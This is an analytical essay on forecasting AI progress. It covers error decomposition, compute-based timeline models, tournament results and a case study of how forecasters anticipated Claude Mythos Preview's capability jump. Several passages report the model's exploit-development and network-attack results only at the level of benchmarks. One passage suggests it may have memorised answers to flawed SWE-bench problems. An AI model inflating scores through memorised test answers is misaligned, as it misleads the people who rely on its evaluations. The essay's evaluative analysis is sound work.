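|---|---|---|---|
| Sees neither toss | Always 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Sees the first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss, but thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0 or 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Sees one real toss and mistakes an unrelated toss for the other | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last forecaster has as much relevant information as the second but scores worse than the one who saw nothing. A forecaster who treats a rumour about a model launch as fact can also score worse than one who saw nothing.

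For real events, the researchers imagine adding up all the evidence for and against an event. Call the total T, scaled to have a variance of 1. The event happens if T is above zero. A forecaster's reading of the evidence is R, and:

bias = mean(R) − mean(T)

information = cov(R, T)

noise = var(R) − cov(R, T)

Information ranges from 0, for someone who knows nothing relevant, to 1, for someone who knows everything. The gain from improving one component depends on the other two, so the researchers calculate it for all six orders in which the three can be improved and average the results.

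They applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers predicted whether something in world affairs would change, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership. The project randomly assigned some people to training or teams. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together.

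Thirty days before the answers were known, untrained individuals averaged a Brier score of 0.19 and superforecasters averaged 0.08. In the model, superforecasters' lower noise accounts for a reduction of 23.5% from the untrained group's score, their lower bias for 15.0% and their additional information for 8.1%. Noise accounts for about half of the modelled improvement and information for about a sixth. For a typical group, removing all noise would cut the Brier score by roughly 50%, while removing all bias or supplying all missing information would each cut it by roughly 25%.

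Training intended to reduce bias worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the training helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers.

The tournament's results do not show that information accounts for only a sixth of the differences between people who forecast AI. The organisers chose varied questions so that specialised knowledge would matter as little as possible, and nobody could look up the answers in an internal calendar. Overconfidence also counts as noise in the model, so "noise" includes more than random carelessness.

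Nobody could repeat the analysis on flagship AI releases yet. The researchers say it is arguably impossible to separate bias from noise for a single event, and their own comparisons used 87 to 191 questions. They also assume that events are independent, which is reasonable for questions about bond yields and the Syrian civil war but less so for releases of AI models that depend on the same chips.

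The method can still help interpret surveys and markets. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information.

Forecasters that start out identical can also come to differ in how much they gain from information and from noise reduction. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules. Training with the Brier score produced the largest estimated gain from information and hardly any from noise reduction, which contributed much more when the model was trained with the log score.

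### One wrong input in a compute model

Long-range compute forecasts make the source of a disagreement easier to identify, because other people can change one input and keep the rest of the reasoning. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published *Biological Anchors*, which estimated how much compute human-level AI would need and when a company could afford it. The forecast centred on the 2050s. Tom Davidson's 2023 version added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, and moved the median to 2043.

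In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with newer data from Epoch AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains the results and also applies most of them to Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly accurate about companies' willingness to spend and the falling price of computation. But they had assumed better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

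The models combine hardware and algorithms into effective compute, the amount of computing older methods would have needed to get the same result. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. At the actual rate, a thousandfold increase takes 2.9 years instead of 5.4. Putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model moves its median from 2043 to 2030.

Better data moved the forecast 13 years earlier without changing the model's structure. Someone who accepted Davidson's reasoning and had the later numbers would have agreed with people who now expect human-level AI around 2030.

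It is less clear that Cotra's original error came only from missing data. The main source was a study of image-recognition models, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved about every 16 months. That is a 68% improvement a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a general ability that no model yet has. In yearly multiples, the error divides into two parts:

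3.0 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.3

(1.68 ÷ 1.3) × (3.0 ÷ 1.68) ≈ 1.3 × 1.8

Cotra's adjustment accounts for the factor of 1.3, and the gap between the image-recognition data and later progress accounts for the factor of 1.8. On a logarithmic scale, about 30% of the error came from the adjustment and 70% from the data.

Even the larger part involved some judgement. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster or slower depending on the difficulty of the task, and the 2012 image test was easy. Cotra couldn't have used that research in 2020, but could have looked for more sources or allowed for a wider range of rates. Cotra admitted having done "very little research" on this input and expected many readers to change it. One critic, Nostalgebraist, noticed at the time, without extra data, how much of the forecast depended on thin evidence.

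### Forecasts that got worse after discussion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest between experts and superforecasters, let participants share information and arguments. Over four months, they forecast many quantities, including the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. They worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

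The experts initially forecast much higher spending than the superforecasters did. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts a lot, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports final medians for 2024 of $60 million for the experts and $35 million for the superforecasters. For later years, the experts' forecasts implied growth of 5.7% to 19.5% a year, and the superforecasters' implied 6.4% to 11%.

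Spending grew far faster than either group's figures imply. Nesov estimates that a leading pretraining run in 2026 uses the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips for three months. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the run costs nearly $900 million. The experts' $60 million, increased at their highest growth rate, reaches $86 million in 2026, about a tenth as much. The superforecasters' figures give $43 million. The experts' original forecasts were therefore closer to what happened than the ones they adopted after hearing everyone's arguments.

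The teams' notes show that forecasters interpreted the same few facts differently. Some thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years and applied a modest multiplier. Others followed Cotra in expecting costs to grow quickly until companies reached the limits of their budgets. Several expected a shortage of training text to keep models small, or pointed to cost-cutting at Google and Meta.

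They disagreed in the same way about algorithms. A tournament question used the same image-recognition record that Cotra had used, in which efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years. Extending the trend gave about a 380-fold improvement by the end of 2024. Other forecasters expected much less because growth that fast rarely lasts, or because nobody was submitting new entries to the public leaderboard.

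Hadshar also compared the forecasts with inputs chosen by Epoch AI in 2023, including spending growth of 34% to 91% a year. Differences between the two could reflect information as well as interpretation, because Epoch AI used research published after the tournament closed. Hadshar then put the forecasters' inputs into Epoch AI's model, which makes it possible to estimate how much the inputs mattered. The table gives the probability of transformative AI by 2070. The tournament defined transformative AI as AI that raises world output by more than 15% in a year.

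| Source of the inputs | Result from Epoch AI's model | The group's own direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 76% | – |
| Experts | 65% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 53% | 3.75% |

Replacing Epoch AI's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the model's probability by 23 percentage points, which still leaves it 49 points from the superforecasters' own forecast. They evidently didn't accept that the model's inputs lead to its conclusion, so giving them Epoch AI's data would probably have left most of the disagreement unresolved.

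The comparison changes only three of the model's inputs (current spending, its yearly growth and the rate of algorithmic progress), and Epoch AI didn't present its default result as its staff's considered opinion. The comparison also concerns an event decades away. Forecasting the release of an AI model due in six months involves fewer steps on which people can disagree.

### Two estimates of GPT-5's size

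The dispute between Nesov and the commenter under Greenblatt's post is closer to a disagreement over an ordinary release forecast. In 2026, the two used largely the same public data on chips, but Nesov estimated that GPT-5 had 300 to 900 billion total parameters and the commenter estimated about 2 trillion.

Nesov's estimate is based on the argument that a flagship model like GPT-5 had to run on all available chips, because chips were scarce and OpenAI couldn't be sure how popular the model would be. Half the memory of an eight-chip H100 server holds about 300 billion parameters at eight bits each. Nesov allows for up to 900 billion because a 300-billion-parameter model might not have been good enough, and because Chinese companies had accepted slower, more expensive service to run larger models.

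The commenter starts from Epoch AI's estimate that, in the third quarter of 2025, about 56% of Microsoft's computing power was in newer Blackwell chips and 44% was in the older generation. The commenter thought OpenAI could use the older chips for research, video and image generation, and its smaller or older language models. If GPT-5 proved too popular, OpenAI could send free users to a cheaper model. It could therefore have designed GPT-5 for the Blackwell servers it was receiving, each with about 1.5 terabytes of memory.

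At four bits each, 2 trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte and fit on one of these servers. The commenter thought GPT-5 had originally used eight bits per parameter, which would take up 2 terabytes and require more than one server. Nesov estimates that doubling a model's size can triple the cost of serving it if the larger model no longer runs efficiently.

Nesov and the commenter disagree about whether OpenAI could count on other work to keep its older chips busy. Nesov assumes that smaller models wouldn't predictably take more than half of the company's computing power, but admits that this may be wrong. The commenter thinks OpenAI could predict GPT-5's share well enough, and points to third-party websites where people still used the older GPT-4 series more than GPT-5 in September 2025.

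Nesov and the commenter appear to disagree about interpretation largely because neither had OpenAI's internal forecast of demand for GPT-5. OpenAI's managers presumably had that forecast and knew how they planned to divide the chips. Without it, Nesov and the commenter had to assume how a sensible company would behave, and they made different assumptions. More public data on chip shipments wouldn't help much, because they already accept roughly the same figures.

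One argument between two people can't show how common this is, but it suggests asking what unknown fact an assumption stands in for before attributing a dispute to differences in judgement.

### Analysts with classified access

If private information were decisive, people with access to secrets should clearly outperform people without it. The best-known test, by Goldstein and co-authors, compared US intelligence analysts with the Good Judgment Project's volunteers on 139 questions about world affairs. The analysts traded in a prediction market on a classified network, while the volunteers relied on public sources. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviews the study.

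The study had no group made up only of superforecasters, though people often summarise its result as superforecasters beating analysts by 30%. The project's best method of combining forecasts was the most accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the analysts' classified prediction market. This method gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. The volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts', and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

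Comparing the two markets is most useful here because both used roughly the same method. The comparison suggests that classified access gave the analysts little overall advantage. The best outside method may have won mainly because of how it combined forecasts, and the analysts' forecasts might have improved as much if they had been combined the same way. The researchers also picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several others were within 2% of it.

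Secret information may still be useful despite the study's results. Analysts could choose their questions, so some may have forecast outside their expertise, such as an East Africa expert predicting the value of the rouble. The classified market also had few trades. And people tend to give secret information more weight than it deserves, which could cancel part of its value.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the intelligence agencies' classified market with 99 forecasts from 41 ordinary analysis reports. The market was more accurate. Both methods drew on people with access to secrets, so the result doesn't contradict Goldstein's. It suggests that how an organisation turns its information into forecasts affects their accuracy even when everyone has access.

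The reports used phrases such as "likely" instead of numbers, so five analysts who hadn't written them gave their own forecasts, read the reports, and then estimated the probabilities the authors had meant. The Brier scores of these estimates ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the readers' own forecasts. Five readers are too few for a precise estimate, but the range shows that people can get very different forecasts from the same documents. On average, reading the reports didn't make the readers' own forecasts more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, questioned whether using readers' estimates was a fair test of the reports, and Stastny and Lehner published a reply.

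An AI lab's internal calendar comes close to showing what will happen, while a secret report on a foreign government rarely does. Comparing forecasters with and without classified information therefore probably understates how much lab insiders know about next month's launch. The comparison may be a better guide to questions that can't be answered directly from internal documents, such as how capable the next generation of models will be.

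### Giving everyone the same evidence

A more direct test is to ask people what they would believe if they all learned the same fact. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, asking whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024.

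The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The researchers then asked both groups to suppose that tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5.

A test result can reduce disagreement among forecasters only if it would surprise some of them. Both groups thought they would learn little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected such scores by 2027.

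The groups also estimated the chance of extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every outcome, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained when the groups supposed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast. The experts mostly took such a speed-up to mean that human-level AI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on that and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects.

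For AI releases, this suggests that forecasters may agree on what a test result means for the next few models while disagreeing about the consequences. But the evidence is thin because the sample was small, individual answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and people may react differently to a real result than to an imagined one.

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave human participants and OpenAI's GPT-4o identical packets of real evidence from before each of 100 events. The events were AI research results and benchmark scores.

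| Task | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Would the advance happen? | 73.0% correct | 52.5% correct |
| Which technical approach would succeed? | 67.0% correct | 40.0% correct |
| When would it become public? (1 is best) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The date score is e^(−0.1 × months of error), averaged over the events. If every forecast were off by the same amount, a score of 0.65 would mean an error of about 4.3 months and 0.54 about 6.2 months. People and the model received the same packets, so the gap has to come from how they used the packets or from what they already knew.

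Prior knowledge may explain much of the difference. The researchers recruited participants after many of the events had happened and told them to skip anything they recognised, but someone who follows AI could remember roughly when a result came out without recognising the paper. Also, GPT-4o was released in 2024 with training data that ended in October 2023, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

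The researchers tested the newer GPT-5.4 differently, without human participants. For events after its training cutoff, letting it search for material from before the cutoff raised its date score by 0.07. Unrestricted search raised the score by another 0.44, which Wu and colleagues call a forecasting gap. Because unrestricted search can find the answer itself, the 0.44 includes uncertainty that no forecaster could have removed in advance, as well as any poor use of the evidence.

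Errors in the same direction are better evidence of poor judgement. Every model in the study tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. In one question, Wu and colleagues told the models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted, even though they all had the up-to-date figure.

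## Claude Mythos Preview: who expected it

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case for comparing forecasters because the record of who knew what, and when, is fairly good. Outsiders learned about the model in stages during the spring of 2026, weeks after Anthropic's staff did.

### From rumour to general release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 |
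| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview |
| Late March | A leak describes a tier of models above Opus |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits access to selected organisations |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7 to everyone |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to everyone |

Before the leak, outsiders had Opus 4.6's benchmark scores, METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for it, news of Anthropic's chip orders, and rumours of something bigger. The leak about the larger Capybara tier gave them good reason to expect a bigger model, but it was a poor basis for predicting a score. Even after the announcement, *Over eight months of progress in two*, whose author had read only second-hand accounts of the leak, put the chance that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier at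 85%.

According to Anthropic, early results during training suggested that the model would be very capable. The company was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access. METR and Epoch AI, two of the main sources of public trend data, tested the model before the announcement, so some people at both organizations had inside information about the next point on the trend.

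Anthropic's public models stayed behind Mythos Preview for two months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company had admitted this about Opus 4.7, the first of them, and Anthropic wrote on 28 May that Opus 4.8 didn't surpass Mythos Preview either. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 15 weeks after staff began using it.

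### The size of the jump

Greenblatt's reading of Anthropic's chart gives 152.6 for Opus 4.6 and 161.0 for Mythos Preview on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic announced the two models 61 days apart. It later fitted a trend of 13.6 points a year to its models up to Opus 4.6, so the jump equals:

(161.0 − 152.6) ÷ (13.6 ÷ 12) ≈ 7.4 months of ordinary progress

Two months had passed, so about 2.3 of those 8.4 points were due anyway. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line on its announcement date:

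5.8 ÷ (13.6 ÷ 12) ≈ 5.1 months ahead of trend

A headline about seven months of progress and one about a five-month lead can therefore describe the same jump.

The "over eight months" in the article's title comes from a different calculation. Anthropic split its trend into an earlier and a later period, fitted a line to each, and compared the slopes. When the split is at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a 4.28-fold increase. The author multiplied that ratio by the two months between the models and got 8.6 months.

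That figure is probably too high. A slope of 67.4 points a year would add about 11 points in two months, but the chart shows a gap of roughly 8. The author noticed the mismatch and suspected a misreading of the chart, but Greenblatt measured the gap in pixels and got nearly the same result. A fitted line doesn't have to pass through the individual scores, so its slope can overstate the difference between two of them.

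Anthropic's estimate falls to 1.86 times if the later period begins at Opus 4.5, because the same jump is then averaged with more months of ordinary progress. A rough calculation with the 13.6-point trend and a single extra gain of 5.8 points shows the effect:

| Length of later period | Ordinary progress | Progress with the jump | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months, from Opus 4.6 | 2.3 points | 8.1 points | 3.5 times |
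| 4.4 months, from Opus 4.5 | 5.0 points | 10.8 points | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 13.6 points | 19.4 points | 1.4 times |

So a one-off jump can produce almost any speed-up, depending on the starting date chosen. Only later models can show whether the underlying pace has changed. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was just 1.0 point above the old line. But it didn't lower Anthropic's estimates, because the calculation includes only models that set a new record.

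Mythos Preview's score of 161.0 is uncertain. Anthropic's index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but few are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. When Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, the model's score varied widely.

### A smaller lead over other companies

Anthropic's trend includes only its own models, while *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 analysis, compares Claude Mythos Preview with models from every lab. Using public scores and Epoch AI's code, it estimates that the model scores 160.35 on Epoch AI's scale. That puts it about one month ahead of the industry trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark and adding several other benchmarks raises the estimated lead to two months.

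Opus 4.6 scores 155.2 on that scale, so these estimates imply a jump of five or six points instead of 8.4. Part of the larger jump may come from Anthropic's choice of tests. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the company may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would raise their scores on its own index.

The size of the lead also depends on which date is used for each model. *How good is Mythos?* points out that its trend uses general release dates for the other models but the announcement date for Mythos Preview. By 9 June, when the public got a comparable model, Anthropic's old trend would have risen another 2.3 points, cutting the lead from five months to about three months. The lead was about 6.5 months if measured from 24 February, when staff got access, but a fair comparison would also need the older models' internal access dates, which would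 move the trend line.

Someone who followed only one benchmark could have been very surprised by Mythos Preview or not surprised at all, depending on the benchmark. In the same analysis, the model was ten months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Verified, three months ahead on the newer SWE-bench Pro, 1.2 months ahead on a test of expert academic questions, and level with the trend on OSWorld.

The ten-month lead is the least reliable. OpenAI had found that at least 82 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems were faulty, often because their tests rejected correct solutions. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, failing only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have memorised some answers during training, although Anthropic argues that memorisation isn't the main reason for its improvement.

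### What forecasters had expected

*Over eight months of progress in two* admits that its author, who relied mainly on public trends, missed the jump. The author's previous article had speculated that the doubling time of time horizons might lengthen to six or seven months. The author hadn't published a probability for a jump of this size, so nobody can calculate their surprisal.

Forecasters couldn't have extended Anthropic's trend line, because Anthropic introduced its version of the index in the Mythos Preview system card. Someone extending that line in early April would have predicted a score of about 155. Better access to past scores would therefore have made little difference unless forecasters also had a reason to expect a departure from the trend.

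Days before Claude Mythos Preview was announced, Greenblatt wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were each developing a much more capable model, and attributed the expected gains largely to bigger or better pretraining. Greenblatt later recalled expecting a jump of five to nine months, but had not written that down. Greenblatt estimated the actual jump at eight months, basing about six on benchmarks and adding the rest for improvements that benchmarks miss. This result was around the 65th percentile of what Greenblatt recalled expecting, though Greenblatt had at first called it about median.

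Greenblatt did publish some related numbers, which were too low. In the post, Greenblatt guessed that the best internal models had a time horizon of a bit under two hours at 80% success. After seeing the ECI scores, Greenblatt expected about 3.5 hours for Mythos Preview. If time horizons double every four months, the difference is a little over three months of progress.

Greenblatt says the expected amount of progress was about right but the specific estimates didn't fully reflect it. This explanation is plausible, and Greenblatt volunteered the mistake. Still, an evaluator who counts only written forecasts should conclude that Greenblatt was moderately surprised.

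Nesov forecast flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters around the end of 2026, and named Gemini 4 and Opus 5 as possible examples. Anthropic apparently moved to a much larger model in 2026, as Nesov's reasoning about its access to Google's chips had suggested. But the model was probably smaller than forecast, at about 10 trillion parameters by Nesov's estimate, and the move came sooner. Mythos Preview appeared almost nine months before the end of the year, and Fable 5 more than six months before.

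The restricted release in April doesn't quite match Nesov's prediction, because by "flagship" Nesov meant a model that serves a company's whole user base. The model names could also mislead someone scoring the forecast. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July but said it was no more capable overall than Fable 5. Fable 5's release date is therefore a better measure of when Anthropic offered a model of the new class to everyone.

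A reader who trusted Nesov's hardware analysis had good reason to expect a larger Anthropic model in 2026. The analysis didn't predict how capable that model would be, so the same reader could still have been surprised by its scores or its hacking skills.

Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what the model could do. In the first weeks of internal use, some claimed it had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In a poll of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave a 50% chance that it could do so after three months of work on the software around it. These people could all use the model, so access alone wasn't enough to make them agree.

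### One system card, several time horizons

After the announcement, outsiders used the published scores to guess the time horizon METR would measure. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, fitted the relationship between combined benchmark scores and time horizons for 14 recent models. A commenter in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a discussion that began on the day of the announcement, used the SWE-bench Verified score to estimate a horizon 5.7 times as long as Opus 4.6's.

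| Forecast | Basis | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue | Combined benchmark score | About 16 hours |
| Donahue | Median from six separate benchmarks | 10.5 hours |
| Commenter | SWE-bench Verified | About 68 hours |
| *Over eight months of progress in two* | Anthropic's highest speed-up estimate | 87 hours |

The differences come mostly from method. To get 87 hours, the author assumed that time horizons had been doubling every three months and divided that by 4.28. The resulting doubling time of 0.7 months allows 2.86 doublings between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview:

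12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours

Using the 7.4 months of ordinary progress calculated from the scores, and a four-month doubling time, the forecast is half as long:

12 × 2^(7.4/4) ≈ 43 hours

Donahue's main estimate may be low. The fitted relationship put Opus 4.6 at about 9 hours, while METR had measured about 12. If it underestimated Mythos Preview in the same proportion, the forecast should have been about 21 hours. At 80% success, the same approach gave 2.7 hours, fairly close to Greenblatt's 3.5.

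METR's May measurement didn't settle the question. Its tasks were unreliable above 16 hours, so they couldn't distinguish well between 21, 43 and 87 hours, and Anthropic's partners had received a stronger version of the model. The 87-hour forecast looks too high in hindsight, because GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched about five months later, reportedly reached around 40 hours, though on different tasks.

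### Forecasts that Mythos Preview may have met early

METR's 16-hour limit also leaves open whether Mythos Preview had already reached Cotra's 24-hour forecast for the end of 2026. It almost certainly hadn't reached Cotra's ECI forecast of 169, since the cross-lab estimates are around 160 or 161.

Greenblatt's post gave a 60% chance that, within six months, an AI agent could create a working attack on a major consumer product such as Chrome or iMessage without human help, using $1 million of computing per target. Mythos Preview may have met this forecast almost immediately. After the announcement, Greenblatt raised the probability to about 80% and thought the forecast might already have come true when Anthropic finished training the model. Software companies had since fixed some of the flaws, which made the forecast harder to judge.

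The scenario *AI 2027* offers a looser comparison. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's timelines, notes in its *AI 2027 Update* that the scenario's leading lab keeps a model internal in January 2027. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public nine months before that. But only a small group knows about the model in the scenario, whereas Anthropic published a long system card and gave dozens of organisations access. The scenario also has an AI become good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, but in late 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

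FutureSearch had made the most conservative of the original timeline forecasts. After the announcement, its forecaster moved the median date for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031, partly because of political events.

According to the same article, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, estimated that competitors could develop similar capabilities in six to 18 months. After four months, OpenAI disclosed that it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra. If Astra was comparable to Mythos Preview, even Graham's low estimate of six months was too long, but the disclosure doesn't compare the two models on a common test.

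### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Public debate about Mythos Preview was mostly about hacking. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, or turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled several cybersecurity tests and estimated a lead of only 0.75 months, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. Its strongest evidence was CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81.8% and almost exactly on trend.

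Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, partly because some of its tasks have inadequate descriptions. Epoch AI also used two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which Mythos Preview made some of its largest gains. The 0.75-month estimate was reasonable given the tests used in May, but Epoch AI's estimate is better because its newer tests could measure a large improvement.

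Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack on a company network. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a clear improvement in a field that was already moving quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. *How good is Mythos?* notes that Opus 4.6 had completed 28 steps in its best attempt. Someone who knew only whether each model finished would have been more surprised than someone who had followed the partial results.

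The evidence on finding unknown flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits to search for flaws, and they might have found many of the same ones by spending that much on older models.

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, whose code had already been heavily checked, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools. Curl is only one project, and an unusually difficult one to improve. Epoch AI thinks the model's main practical advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which saves people time.

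### Size, research or selection

The model's larger size probably caused part of the jump. The leak described a larger tier, and before the results were public, Greenblatt expected bigger or better pretraining. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that the model fits the trend after accounting for its size and the time since the previous model, though being able to increase size again was effectively a break in the trend. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* interprets Opus 4.7's return to the old trend line as further evidence for this explanation.

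Training compute alone is less convincing. The estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP is about what Epoch AI's long-term industry trend predicts, and Greenblatt later lowered it to perhaps half that. Anthropic could still have exceeded its own past trend by catching up with the industry. Outsiders could have anticipated a larger model from chip deliveries, power contracts and the leak. To predict its scores, they would also have needed results from Anthropic's smaller training runs, because GPT-4.5 had been disappointing despite its very large size.

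Anthropic credits the gain to research advances by its staff and says it interviewed the people involved to check that AI hadn't contributed much. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to share. The interviews address whether people or AI made the advances, but they don't show how much of the gain came from new methods rather than a larger model, and both could have mattered.

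If the new methods had been easy to apply to any model, Opus 4.7 might have benefited from them too. Its ordinary score slightly favours an explanation tied to size, but Anthropic may have trained most of it before the methods were ready. Opus 4.7 may also have been trained on Mythos Preview's outputs and might otherwise have fallen below the trend. Before the announcement, only people who had seen the internal experiments could have known about a research advance.

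Selection is another possibility, because people discuss the releases that stand out. Suppose that each release has a 5% chance of landing five months ahead of trend through luck or a favourable choice of tests. Among 20 independent releases, the chance of at least one such result is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Anthropic tested for a related problem, that every new model might look like a break in the trend when it first appears, by recalculating its index at each past release date using only the data available then. It still considers its choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty. The small lead over other labs suggests that this choice exaggerated the general jump, but the gains on harder exploitation tests make it unlikely that the jump was only luck. A forecaster could have estimated the risk of selection in advance by recording how far each earlier release was from its trend.
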